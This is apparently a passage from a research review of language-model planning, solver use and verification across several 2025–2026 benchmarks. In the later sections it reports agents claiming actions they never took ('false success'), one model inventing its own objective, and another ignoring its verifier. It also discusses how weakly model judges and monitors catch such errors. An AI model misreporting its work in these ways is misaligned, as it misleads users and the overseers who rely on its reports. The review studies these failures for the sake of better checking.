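Similarly, a model might correctly tell an organiser that 175 visitors were possible but then propose B, C and D, which would cost 1,050 euros. GPT-5.5 rarely got the verdict itself wrong, and with the sandbox it did so on 7 of the 329 problems.

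### Tool rounds and brute-force loops

The researchers used the logs to estimate the effect of a smaller tool budget, counting only the correct answers a model had reached within a given number of rounds. Cutting the budget from eight rounds to four would have lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.5% to 33.7%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 62.3% to 28.0%, and GPT-5.5's from 80.9% to 63.2%. With a single round, GPT-5.5 would have scored 19.5% and Sonnet 0%. Most successful runs took several rounds of writing, running and correcting a program.

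With four rounds of tool use, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 all scored lower than they did with no tools. This probably exaggerates the harm of a low limit, because the models did not know how many rounds they had and could have skipped some exploratory calls if they had known. Still, a product that permits only one or two tool calls may lose most of the benefit of a solver.

Many of the calls did not use a solver. The researchers sorted each model's Python calls by the library they used:

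- Grok 4.20 used Z3 in 44% of its calls.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro used a SAT library in 32% and Z3 in 26%.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly wrote brute-force loops, which try possibilities one after another. These made up 60% and 54% of their calls.
- GPT-5.5 wrote such loops in 47% of its calls and used a SAT library or Z3 in 41%.
- Llama used a library for analysing networks in half of its calls.

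Claude Opus 4.7 beat Grok 4.20 by 11 points despite using solvers less. A loop that tries every choice can be as reliable as a solver when there are few enough choices. The experiment measures the value of being able to run code, but not how much of that value came from the solvers.

### Problems chosen because models fail them

These error rates are not reliable estimates for everyday requests, because a problem entered the set only if at least one of the six frontier models had failed it. Such a filter also tends to keep problems with unclear wording or incorrect grading, since models fail those too. It also puts those six models at a disadvantage against the other six, whose failures did not affect the selection.

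On an easier set of 266 problems from the same generator, the six frontier models scored between 72.6% and 87.6% alone and between 87.2% and 91.7% with the sandbox. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse with the sandbox, falling from 82.7% to 71.8%.

### Tasks from paid industrial projects

*OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks much closer to professional work. The 31 tasks come from paid operations research projects in 10 industries, worth $3.68 million in total. The agents received the client's original brief and data, with identifying details removed, and had to deliver a plan in the required format.

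The brief left out facts that only the client knew, so agents could question a simulated client at any point. One language model picked the relevant facts from a fixed list, an ordinary program checked that the agent was allowed to have them, and a second language model worded the reply. Each reply could reveal up to three new facts but could not give advice on how to model the problem.

Hidden verifiers then checked the delivery against every hard constraint. Some tasks have several test cases, and failing any one made the whole delivery infeasible. The researchers compared the quality of each feasible delivery with that of the solution the client had accepted from human experts. Eleven models attempted each task five times in Claude Code, Anthropic's software that lets a model write and run programs.

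| Model | Feasible deliveries (%) | Quality when feasible (experts = 100) | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4 | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5 | 100.6 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.6 | 100.4 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 78.7 | 99.1 | 78.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.4 | 100.0 | 77.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 74.2 | 98.2 | 72.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 69.7 | 99.4 | 69.3 |
| Hy4 preview | 66.5 | 100.6 | 66.9 |
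| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 65.2 | 99.5 | 64.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 62.6 | 101.0 | 63.2 |
| Hy3 | 45.2 | 96.9 | 43.8 |

The overall score is feasibility multiplied by quality, so an infeasible delivery counts as zero. Grok 4.6 had the highest feasibility, meeting the constraints in 137 of its 155 runs (88.39%). Its overall score was 13.45 points below the experts', and 11.61 of those points came from infeasible deliveries. When they met the constraints, all eleven models came within about three points of the experts' quality or exceeded it. This comparison may somewhat overstate the models' quality, because it leaves out the tasks they failed, which were probably harder.

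The software around the model also greatly affected feasibility. In Codex, OpenAI's counterpart to Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Sol's feasibility rose from 84.5% to 92.9%, the highest in the study, while GLM-5.3-Flash's fell from 62.6% to 36.8%. An error rate measured in one product may therefore be badly wrong for the same model in another.

### Where the industrial errors began

Operations research experts read the agents' work and traced each confirmed error to where it began. Most models erred more in formulating the problem than in programming. Implementation and delivery was the largest of the eight error categories for only two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Hy3, at about a third of their errors.

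Claude Opus 5's main problem was static constraints, which are rules that don't depend on what happened earlier, such as a capacity limit. They accounted for 42.7% of its errors. Hy4 preview and GLM-5.3-Flash often got wrong how one period affects the next, for example that stock left over on Monday is available on Tuesday. Such mistakes made up 28.7% of Hy4 preview's errors and 25.5% of GLM-5.3-Flash's.

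About 70% of the errors by Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 came from the objective or the treatment of uncertainty. One task, for example, is to make a relocation plan that copes as well as possible with 16 prescribed bad cases. An agent that planned with the day's actual demand would be using information it could not have had. Such errors can make a plan worse but leave it feasible, which is consistent with these two models having the lowest quality scores after Hy3.

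Missing information also caused problems. Depending on the model, agents asked 86.7% to 98.3% of their questions to the client before writing any code to solve the task. Between 10.6% and 37.0% of these early questions led to a confirmed fix, compared with about 71% of the questions Hy4 preview asked about a complete plan that had not yet passed its own checks. Late questions are bound to produce more fixes because they usually concern a specific problem, but the agents probably still asked too few of them.

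### How agents and experts used solvers

Agents called a general-purpose solver in 78.0% of tasks, and experts did so in 93.5%. Agents relied more on simple construction rules, such as assigning the largest order first (29.6% of tasks against 19.4%), and on listing all candidates (12.3% against 3.2%). Experts more often split a problem into smaller ones (41.9% against 23.2%) or ruled out parts of the search in advance (45.2% against 27.3%).

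Calling a solver more often did not reliably make deliveries feasible. Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max both called one in 87.1% of tasks, the highest share of any model, but Doubao had the third-lowest feasibility. This makes sense if most errors arise in the formulation, which a solver cannot correct. *OR-License* did not test models without solvers, so it provides an estimate of q for difficult professional work but not of p. For the best model in each product, q was about 7% to 12%.

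### Valid plans that achieve almost nothing

Agents can do better at meeting constraints when they have a verifier. *AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five agent systems on 35 space-mission problems, five from each of seven families. A single observation problem can involve 28 satellites and nearly 2,000 tasks over 12 hours. Plans must respect limits on timing, visibility, energy and data. Each agent had two hours, eight processor cores, libraries for optimisation and orbital mechanics, and a tool for checking its plan before submission.

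GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 submitted valid plans for all 35 problems. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so for 34, Claude Opus 4.6 for 26 and MiniMax M2.7 for 23. The table compares GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 with the best specialised solver result. Better plans score higher, and an invalid plan scores zero.

| Problem family | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Best solver result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduling Earth observations | 73 | 72 | 76 |
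| Covering regions of the Earth | 72 | 73 | 86 |
| Designing a relay network | 65 | 58 | 62 |
| Designing satellites' orbits to revisit targets | 70 | 73 | 71 |
| Sharing antenna time (SatNet) | 69 | 66 | 62 |
| Selecting photographs (SPOT-5) | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| Taking stereo images | 69 | 0 | 96 |

Kimi's stereo plans met every hard constraint but were almost worthless. A stereo image needs two photographs of the same place from suitable angles, and the photographs in Kimi's plans rarely formed usable pairs. A validity rate should therefore be accompanied by a measure of the plans' value.

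A verifier also doesn't help if the agent ignores its results. MiniMax M2.7 sometimes relied on its own simulator when the verifier gave a different result, and sometimes stopped as soon as a plan was valid. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes treated the data files as a full description of the task, made up an objective and optimised that instead. The stereo failures were partly due to the benchmark's documentation, which was ambiguous about which direction counted as positive for one of the camera angles.

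Two systems achieved perfect validity, which supports giving agents a verifier, but the study does not compare the same systems with and without one. Each family has only five problems, so small differences from the solver results mean little, though the large gaps on stereo images and regional coverage are harder to dismiss.

### Adding one sentence to a familiar problem

Another way to measure the effect of constraints is to add restrictions, in ordinary language, to problems that models already solve. Huang and colleagues did this in a benchmark called CoPE. It has 100 Blocksworld problems with 2 to 15 blocks and 100 CoinCollector problems, where an agent has to find a coin in a house with 3 to 11 rooms. Annotators wrote 100 constraints for each kind of problem and paired each constraint with a suitable problem.

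The constraints fall into four categories. Some change the starting position and some change the goal. Others restrict the actions, for example by requiring the yellow block to be moved immediately after the red one. The rest restrict the situations that may arise during the plan, for example by forbidding any stack from ever having more than one block.

The table shows the percentage of problems that Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model tested, solved before and after the researchers added a constraint. In the last column, the model first translated the problem without the constraint and then edited the translation to include it.

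| Problem set | Model plans alone | Translates into PDDL | Translates, then edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld, 2–15 blocks | 98 → 59 | 97 → 60 | 97 → 74 |
| Blocksworld, 50 blocks | 97 → 42 | 72 → 29 | 71 → 43 |
| Blocksworld, meaningless names | 88 → 25 | 100 → 31 | 100 → 55 |
| CoinCollector | 93 → 57 | 90 → 52 | 88 → 57 |

The drop occurred even with a planner, because the model still had to express the new constraint in PDDL. Editing a finished translation often worked better than writing everything at once. The choice of formal language also mattered. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 42% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems when it wrote Z3 code, even without a constraint. PDDL3, a version of PDDL with syntax for constraints, gave about the same results as ordinary PDDL.

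Constraints that change the start or the goal contradict the rest of the prompt. In one example, a red block is on a blue one in the original problem, but both are on the table in the added sentence. Some failures may therefore come from ambiguity about which statement to follow. An ordinary spending limit doesn't contradict the prompt, so it may cause a smaller drop in performance.

*LexiCon* avoids such contradictions and varies the number of constraints. Its generator finds the shortest plan for a problem, then adds constraints that rule out that plan but leave the problem solvable. In one example, an agent can reach a red ball in 4 actions. The generator then requires that a green door stay locked, that the agent visit a certain room, and that a purple box be in another room at that time or later. With these constraints, the shortest plan takes 14 actions.

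The benchmark has 150 problems in each of five environments, divided equally between 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 constraints. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, found the shortest plan for 76% of Blocksworld problems with one constraint. With 3, 5, 7 and 10 constraints, the figure fell to 30%, 26%, 10% and 0%. With ten constraints, most models failed to find any valid plan, even a longer one, for most problems. They tried actions that were impossible at that point, lost track of where things were, or misread a constraint.

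This decline is roughly what independent errors would produce. If o3 had a 76% chance of handling each constraint correctly, it would succeed on 44% of problems with three constraints, 25% with five, 15% with seven and 6% with ten. The observed figures are mostly a little lower, but each rests on only 30 problems. Added constraints also make the plans longer, so the test can't separate the effect of more constraints from that of longer plans. Newer models should have a much higher success rate per constraint. At 99%, for example, a model would still get about 90% of plans with ten constraints right.

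### Models that rival planners

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more competition planning tasks than the best planner that Corrêa and colleagues tested, but answered only 51.7% of the *MathConstraint* problems correctly without tools. These results are compatible because the two tests require different things.

The competition tasks left out numeric limits, which are central to most industrial projects. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 met all such limits in the space missions, but they had code to do the sums and a verifier to check the result. A model that plans in text has to keep every total correct by itself.

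The number of acceptable answers also matters. The competition accepted any valid plan, and a typical Blocksworld problem has a huge number of them. In *MathConstraint*, the twelve models averaged 61.1% without tools on a group of network-building problems that tend to have many solutions, and 29.0% on the rest, which often have few. In the organiser's request, 19 of the 32 choices respect both limits, but requiring 175 visitors leaves only one.

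Problem size is a less reliable guide to whether a model will succeed. In CoPE, Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of the unconstrained problems with 50 blocks, while Jiang and colleagues found that it solved 20% or fewer with 30 blocks. The goals may explain much of this difference. In the 50-block example that Huang and colleagues print, most blocks end up on the table and no finished stack has more than four, so the model mainly has to take a tall tower apart. In *MathConstraint*, the time a solver needed for a problem was also only weakly correlated (−0.15) with whether models got it right.

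A competition task also gives the model every fact it needs in two files. In *OR-License*, agents had to discover what the client had left out, and planning skill can't make up for a limit the agent never learns about.

The choice of problems can also favour one side. *MathConstraint* left out any problem that its own solver could not settle within an hour, so a correctly used solver could in principle answer everything. Fan and colleagues instead chose problems complex enough to strain the planners, and GPT-5.2 came out far ahead. Someone who wants p and q for open-day budgets would learn more from running fifty real budgets with and without a solver than from either kind of benchmark.

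## Can a model check its own plan?

If a model could reliably find its own mistakes, an outside verifier would add little, and the LLM-Modulo loop could do without its programs.

### Why checking looks easier than planning

Checking a choice of activities takes a program far less work than finding the best one, and one might expect the same of a language model. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that people use "generation-verification gap" for several different things, including this computational gap and the gap between recall and recognition, as when someone can pick a name from a list but can't remember it unprompted. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that to write a chain of reasoning, a model has to find a sequence of steps that holds together from start to finish, but to check one it only has to check whether each step follows.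 Pati and colleagues found that models can also say correctly that a solution exists when they can't produce it.

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) doubt that the computational argument that checking a plan is easier than making one applies to language models. The argument concerns how many operations an algorithm needs, which is irrelevant if a model is piecing together its answer from similar text. Even if the model does reason, the same flaw may cause errors in both its plan and its check.

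Suppose the model misreads the organiser's table and takes D's cost to be 250 euros, the figure in the row below. B, C and D then seem to cost exactly 1,000 euros and bring the 180 visitors the director wants. If the model uses the same wrong figure in its check, the plan will pass, however carefully the model adds up. The model would be more likely to catch a mistake in the addition, because it probably wouldn't make the same one twice.

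A model's check can let through many more wrong plans if it repeats the misreadings that produced them. If 10% of plans are wrong and the check misses one mistake in ten, 1% of all plans are both wrong and approved. But if half of the mistakes come from misreadings that the check always repeats, and it misses one in ten of the rest, the figure rises to 5.5%.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four kinds: the Game of 24 (combining four numbers to make 24), graph colouring, ordinary Blocksworld and disguised Blocksworld. GPT-4 proposed a solution, then judged it in response to a separate prompt. The researchers added any criticism to the prompt for the next attempt, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, they ran the same loop with a sound program as the judge.

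The first three columns of figures below show the percentage of problems solved, with the program reporting the first error it found. The last two show how often GPT-4's own checks were wrong in a separate test on a larger set of proposed solutions.

| Problem | One attempt | GPT-4 checks | Program checks | Wrong solutions GPT-4 accepted (%) | Correct solutions GPT-4 rejected (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
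| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 10.4 | 20.7 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 6.5 | 95.8 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 18.6 | 15.5 |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0.5 | 97.1 |

Self-checking lowered the score on three of the four tasks, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct solutions and then produced worse ones. On graph colouring, its verdicts were right 72.4% of the time, compared with 76.4% for a program that rejected everything. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes worked out that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

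The researchers also sent the same prompt up to 15 times without feedback, stopping when the program accepted an answer. This solved 40% of the graph colouring problems and 9% of the disguised Blocksworld problems, slightly more than with feedback. Feedback did help on ordinary Blocksworld, where repetition alone solved only 68%. Much of the loop's benefit therefore came from extra guesses, but those guesses were useful only because a program could check them. Taking the most common of 15 answers, without the program, barely improved on a single attempt.

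These results describe a model from 2023. Its most striking failure, rejecting nearly every correct answer, does not appear in the later planning tests, where models mainly err by accepting wrong plans.

### Working through every step

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) got much better results in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, using models only a year or so newer. The Google DeepMind team told the model to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, decide whether they held, and write out the resulting state, which is essentially what the verifier VAL does.

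On 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when it took a majority vote of five such checks after each attempt. With VAL checking the plans instead, it reached 91.5%. On the disguised problems, self-checking raised the score from 22.3% to 37.8%, about the same as with VAL, so almost all the remaining failures there came from planning. Self-checking fell further behind VAL on problems with up to seven blocks, where the score was 79.5% with a single self-check per round and 92.7% with VAL.

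Most of this improvement came from the wording of the prompt. On another set of those larger problems, the score rose from about 56% with no check to 79.5% with the full instructions. It fell to 74.4% when the researchers removed the domain rules, to 64.0% when they also removed the numbered procedure, and to 57.5% when the prompt no longer asked the model to verify each action. The best result on the 600 problems also used eight worked examples of checks, which the researchers had tested against VAL.

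A critic without such a procedure may achieve little. In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 models reviewed each of their own actions before taking it. With this review, the share of solvable tasks that ended in an illegal action barely changed, from 67% to 66%. The share that ran out of turns rose from 0.6% to 15.0%, because every rejected proposal used up a turn.

When the rules already exist in PDDL, running VAL is safer and takes less compute than having a model imitate it. Imitation is more useful for requests whose rules nobody has written in a formal language.

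### Reasoning models

Newer models check much of their work before they answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models on nine tasks, including Sudoku and small satisfiability problems. They measured how much more often a model's answers were right after a check filtered them. If 70% of all answers are right and 80% of the accepted ones are, the gain is 10 percentage points.

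Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model of a different family check them. Models that solved problems more accurately were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek reasoning models gained almost nothing from a separate self-check.

The researchers suspect that these models have already done most of the checking they can. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Counting phrases can't show whether a model checked anything, but the explanation is plausible because the model has probably already missed any mistake that remains in its final answer once. The largest model in the study had 72 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

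Better models also make mistakes that are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by the small Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, while a strong one may miss a case early and then reason consistently from there. Similar blind spots in the two Qwen models could also explain part of the drop.

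Checking solutions seems to be partly a separate skill from producing them. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models became much better at judging solutions, including other models' solutions, after training on that task. Training them only to produce solutions improved their checking little and sometimes made it worse.

### Asking a second model

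A second model might catch mistakes the first one misses. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Six models judged the same set of wrong answers without being told which model had written each one. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each author's mistakes were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it. At those odds, a model that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 37% and 68% of its own.

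But different models also share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions that each had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure of similarity.

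Adding more models doesn't necessarily correct one model's mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the models tested chose the right answer. But a majority vote of 15 models scored only 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. The models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

Multiple-choice tests probably overstate the problem for plans, since a plan can go wrong in far more than three ways. But the second model can let the first model's mistake through just by missing it, even if it wouldn't make that mistake itself.

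### A model that checks customer-service work

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, evaluated a final check on agents' completed work. A harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions, runs its tools and determines when it has finished. In τ²-bench, a public benchmark, the agents handled simulated requests to a shop or an airline, such as returning an order or changing a booking. A hidden program then scored each episode, mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one.

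One experiment gave agents either a prewritten plan for the task or the same number of shuffled words from the shop's policy. The real plans raised success by 7.17 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 1.15 to 13.36. The gain was about 13 points on the more complex tasks and 2 on the simpler ones. The analysis covered four models, and removing either of two of them widens the interval to include zero, so the evidence is fairly fragile. The study also has no record of what whoever wrote the plans knew about the correct answers at the time.

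Zhang and colleagues call the final check a verifier, but it was the same language model that had just done the work. For this check, the model read at most the last eight messages, cut to 300 characters each, and had no access to the database. Ordinary software only looked for the word "INCOMPLETE" in its reply. The hidden scoring program had no part in the decision.

In the shop test, the check rejected 83 of 137 invalid episodes (61%) and withheld 16 of 92 correct ones (17%), for about 0.8 cents per episode. Wrong results that the system treated as complete fell from 57% of all episodes to 21%. This is a large improvement for little money, but the agents were wrong so often that at least 38% of the episodes the check released were still wrong (48 wrong and at most 76 correct). In the smaller airline test, the check again caught 61% of the invalid episodes but withheld 7 of the 17 correct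 ones.

The check also came too late to prevent damage. If an agent had refunded the wrong order, rejecting the episode did not reverse the refund. It is better to check a plan before anyone carries it out.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found model judges much less useful on the same benchmark. The study looked for "false success", where an agent tells the customer it has done something the database shows it has not. False success made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. In its reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking that it had.

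Advani asked five judge models to tell these false successes from real ones. Each judge's score is the chance that it rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. No judge exceeded 0.65, even when given the full task specification. A simple classifier trained on the words in the agents' messages scored about 0.83, but when it flagged 10% of episodes, about half of those were false alarms.

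The check in Zhang and colleagues' shop would score about 0.72 on that scale. Its task was probably easier, because its invalid episodes could include some in which the agent openly failed, which would be clear from the last few messages. The conversation contains much less evidence for a judge when the agent sounds equally confident in valid and invalid episodes.

### What an imperfect check does to 100 episodes

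Suppose an agent completes 100 episodes and gets 30 wrong. A check with the shop's error rates catches 61% of the wrong ones, about 18, and releases the other 12. It also withholds 17% of the 70 correct ones, about 12, and releases 58. The share of wrong results falls from 30% to about 17% (12 of the 70 released), but about two in five of the withheld episodes are correct.

Checking all 100 episodes costs 79 cents, so the main drawback is that the check withholds 12 correct results. It is worth using if releasing a wrong result does at least about two-thirds as much harm as withholding a correct one. If the agent got only 10 episodes wrong, the same check would catch 6 of them and withhold 15 correct results. Releasing a wrong result would then have to do at least about two and a half times as much harm as withholding a correct one, or more if the remaining mistakes were harder to catch.

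Zhang and colleagues estimate that on high-risk tasks, the check is worth about $97 per episode if each wrong release costs $200, compared with $35 for the prewritten plans. If each wrong release costs $2, the plans are worth slightly more than the check. But the researchers deduct nothing for correct results that the check withholds, so their estimates favour the check.

A second check with the same error rates could also be required to approve each result from the agent with 30 wrong episodes. If the two checks make independent errors, about 5 wrong results and 48 correct ones pass both, which lowers the wrong share to 9%. If they always make the same errors, the second check changes nothing. Two real models would fall between these cases, and a second run of the same model would probably be closer to the second.

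Some model checks are much better than the shop's. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which a model critic found up to 90% of the faults in plans and raised no false alarms. At those rates, a check would pass all 70 correct results and only 3 of the 30 wrong ones. But the rates could differ for a new kind of request, so they would need to be measured first.

### The same 100 episodes with a program

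Now suppose a sound program tests the results against the stated constraints, which are simple enough that it never rejects a result that meets them. If all 30 wrong results break a stated constraint, the program releases only the 70 correct ones. If only 20 do, it also releases the other 10, so 12.5% of the released results are wrong. The program beats the shop's check on this measure as long as at least 16 of the 30 wrong results break a stated constraint. It also withholds no correct results.

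Most of the errors that matter in an event budget are probably of this kind, but travel is harder. In *TREK*, GPT-5.6's itineraries were usually physically possible but met all of the traveller's stated and implied needs on only 50.7% of solvable tasks. A program that tested only whether the traveller could make each connection would miss most of these failures.

Programs can check an agent's actions as well as its sums. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a system in which every tool has a declared effect, such as creating a calendar event. A program replays the agent's calls on a fresh copy of the data, then tests whether the goal holds and nothing else has changed. This would catch the refund that an agent announced but never made. The tasks in that system came with a formal goal, but for a real customer someone would first have to work out the goal from the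 conversation.

A program and a model can also share the checking. If the program catches 20 of the 30 errors and the shop's check catches its usual share of the other 10, the system releases 58 correct results and 4 wrong ones, so about 6% of the released results are wrong. It would still withhold 12 correct results, so it may be better to show the model's objections to the user as questions than to let them block the plan.

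### Choosing a check

Self-checking is enough when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to fix, as with a list of errands that the user will read anyway. It works best when the model rereads the original request and writes out each condition and each total. Just asking a reasoning model "are you sure?" probably adds little.

A second model makes more sense for judgements that no program can make, such as whether an event sounds welcoming. It should preferably come from a different model family. The prompt should list what the plan has to cover, because models can overlook omissions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that models noticed contradictions in a chain of reasoning 70–94% of the time but missing steps only 30–68% of the time. For example, a model may not notice that a budget leaves out volunteer hours, because nothing in the budget looks wrong.

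A program should check any plan that somebody will rely on to meet a spending limit, a capacity or a timetable. A capable model can often write the check. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), models translated plans and their requirements into a formal language for a program to test. The verdicts were right 95.9% of the time with GPT-5 and about 52% with GPT-4o, though some of GPT-5's translations passed without fully matching the original plan. The organiser's check is much simpler. A spreadsheet that takes its costs and hours directly from the table would show that B, C and D cost 1,050 euros, even if the model had misread D's cost both times.

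## Does the solver receive the problem the user meant?

Suppose the organiser says "at most 1,000 euros" and the language model writes "less than 1,000 euros". B, C and E together cost exactly 1,000 euros, so the solver rules out that combination. It returns B, D and E, for 165 visitors, and proves that no better choice exists. The proof is correct for the problem the solver received, but B, C and E would have brought ten more visitors within the organiser's actual budget. If the director had asked for at least 170 visitors, the solver would have reported that no plan exists.

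Checking the finished plan doesn't reveal this mistake. B, D and E cost 950 euros and take 10 hours, so they pass the organiser's checks on total cost and total time. The table compares this mistake with three others.

| Mistake in the translation | Solver's "optimal" plan | Does a check of cost and hours catch it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "At most 1,000" becomes "less than 1,000" | B, D and E, 165 visitors | No, the plan is affordable |
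| 1,000 becomes 10,000 | B, C and D, 180 visitors | Yes, the plan costs 1,050 euros |
| D's cost becomes 250 | B, C and D, 180 visitors | Yes, if the check takes its costs from the table |
| The limit on hours is missing | B, C and E, 175 visitors | No, the plan happens to be right |

A constraint that is too strict may make the solver miss the best plan or wrongly report that none exists. If a constraint is too loose or missing, the solver may return a plan that breaks a real limit, which a check can catch. The missing limit on hours does no harm this time because the best affordable plan, B, C and E, takes exactly 10 hours. If the volunteers had only 9 hours next year, the same program would still return this 10-hour plan.

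### Programs that run but solve the wrong problem

*SemOPT* (2026) distinguishes syntactic errors, which crash the program or make the solver report the problem as infeasible, from semantic errors, where the program returns an answer but its constraints or objective don't match the request. Software can detect a syntactic error from the crash or the infeasible result. However, this classification can mistake a correct translation for an error, because an impossible request is infeasible even when translated correctly. If the software then asks for a new version, the model may loosen a limit that the user intended.

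Semantic errors are common. In *NLData2Opt* (2026), models' programs consistently ran more often than they reached the right objective value. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that on Planetarium, an older benchmark, models usually wrote PDDL with valid syntax, but only 24.8% to 34.2% of it described the right problem.

### Is translating more accurate than solving directly?

In *Reality Check*, Amonkar and colleagues compared the two approaches on 100 problems from each of four datasets: scheduling meetings, planning trips, visiting friends around a town, and logic puzzles. They tested four reasoning models (GPT-5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B) and two models without extended reasoning. Each model either answered directly or wrote a program, in plain Python or in code for Z3. If the program crashed or found no plan, the model could revise it up to five times.

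Translation usually did worse. It lost in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset according to the paper's abstract, or 16 according to the results section (12 of 16 for the reasoning models and 4 of 8 for the others). Either count is roughly two-thirds of the combinations, and the losses include every combination for trip planning. These counts don't distinguish narrow losses from wide ones, and on the easier datasets the translations were fairly good.

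More surprisingly, translation also got much worse as problems grew. In 10 of 12 combinations, Python translations succeeded less than half as often on the fifth of problems with the most constraints as on the fifth with the fewest. A formalization stays short, but each extra constraint is another chance to make an error.

Revision fixed most crashes and most cases where the program found no plan. It could not fix wrong plans, because the solver gives no error message when it returns one. The researchers examined 80 failures by hand and found that most came from wrongly stated constraints, which made up 95% of the semantic errors for Qwen3. In one case the model treated a start time as an end time, and in another it wrote 9:16 instead of 9:18. Missing constraints were much less common in this count, although the paper's conclusion attributes the failures to them.

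The deliberately minimal prompt showed the output format but no example translation, whereas Hao and colleagues wrote out most of the steps for their travel planner. The result therefore applies to cases where someone simply tells a model to use a solver.

A later study from the same lab reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave four newer models 600 projects with 5 to 100 steps. Some steps had to wait for others, and the aim was to finish as early as possible. The models planned 39% of the projects correctly by themselves. When they wrote a schedule specification for the CP-SAT solver instead, 94% were correct. On projects with 100 steps, accuracy fell to 5% for direct planning and 83% with CP-SAT, although three of the four models stayed above 94% with CP-SAT.

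Translation into PDDL2.1, a version of PDDL with durations, succeeded only 5% of the time. In the CP-SAT specification, "step 2 comes before step 4" is a single entry. In PDDL2.1, the model has to define a fact such as "step 2 is done", make step 2 produce it, make step 4 require it, and keep the goal consistent with both. The PDDL2.1 files contained only about 10% of the required dependencies, compared with 99% for CP-SAT. In a separate test, the models listed the steps, durations and dependencies, and an ordinary program converted the list into PDDL2.1. Accuracy rose from 0.1% to 79.3%, so the models could extract this information but could not reliably express it in PDDL2.1.

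These results probably differ from those in the *Reality Check* because the models only had to fill in a form that suited the problem, instead of writing a whole program. The researchers had also generated the descriptions from complete lists of steps, so no facts were missing. The advantage shrank when requests changed during the work. On a set of kitchen tasks, accuracy with CP-SAT fell from 98.8% to 46.1% when the models had to rewrite the specification after each change. It recovered to 84.5% when they updated only the constraints that the change affected.

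### Three ways of writing a solver

In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) studied how the form of a program affects its reliability, using 4,577 instances of 100 kinds of problem, such as rostering bus drivers and placing warehouses. For each kind, a model wrote one program that had to handle every instance within 256 seconds. The program could be plain Python that did its own search, Python that called CP-SAT, or MiniZinc, which CP-SAT then solved.

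The first figure in each cell is the percentage of all instances that the program answered correctly. The figure in brackets is the percentage of returned answers that were correct.

| Form of the program | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain Python | 29.1 (60.9) | 63.4 (81.2) | 60.6 (85.6) |
| Python calling CP-SAT | 43.9 (83.9) | 70.2 (89.3) | 71.6 (87.8) |
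| MiniZinc | 30.0 (88.8) | 52.2 (92.4) | 54.4 (92.5) |

Python with CP-SAT gave the most correct answers for every model. MiniZinc had the highest share of correct answers among those it returned, partly because its checks reject some faulty programs before the solver starts. It also answered fewer instances, and those may have been easier on average, so the figures in brackets aren't directly comparable.

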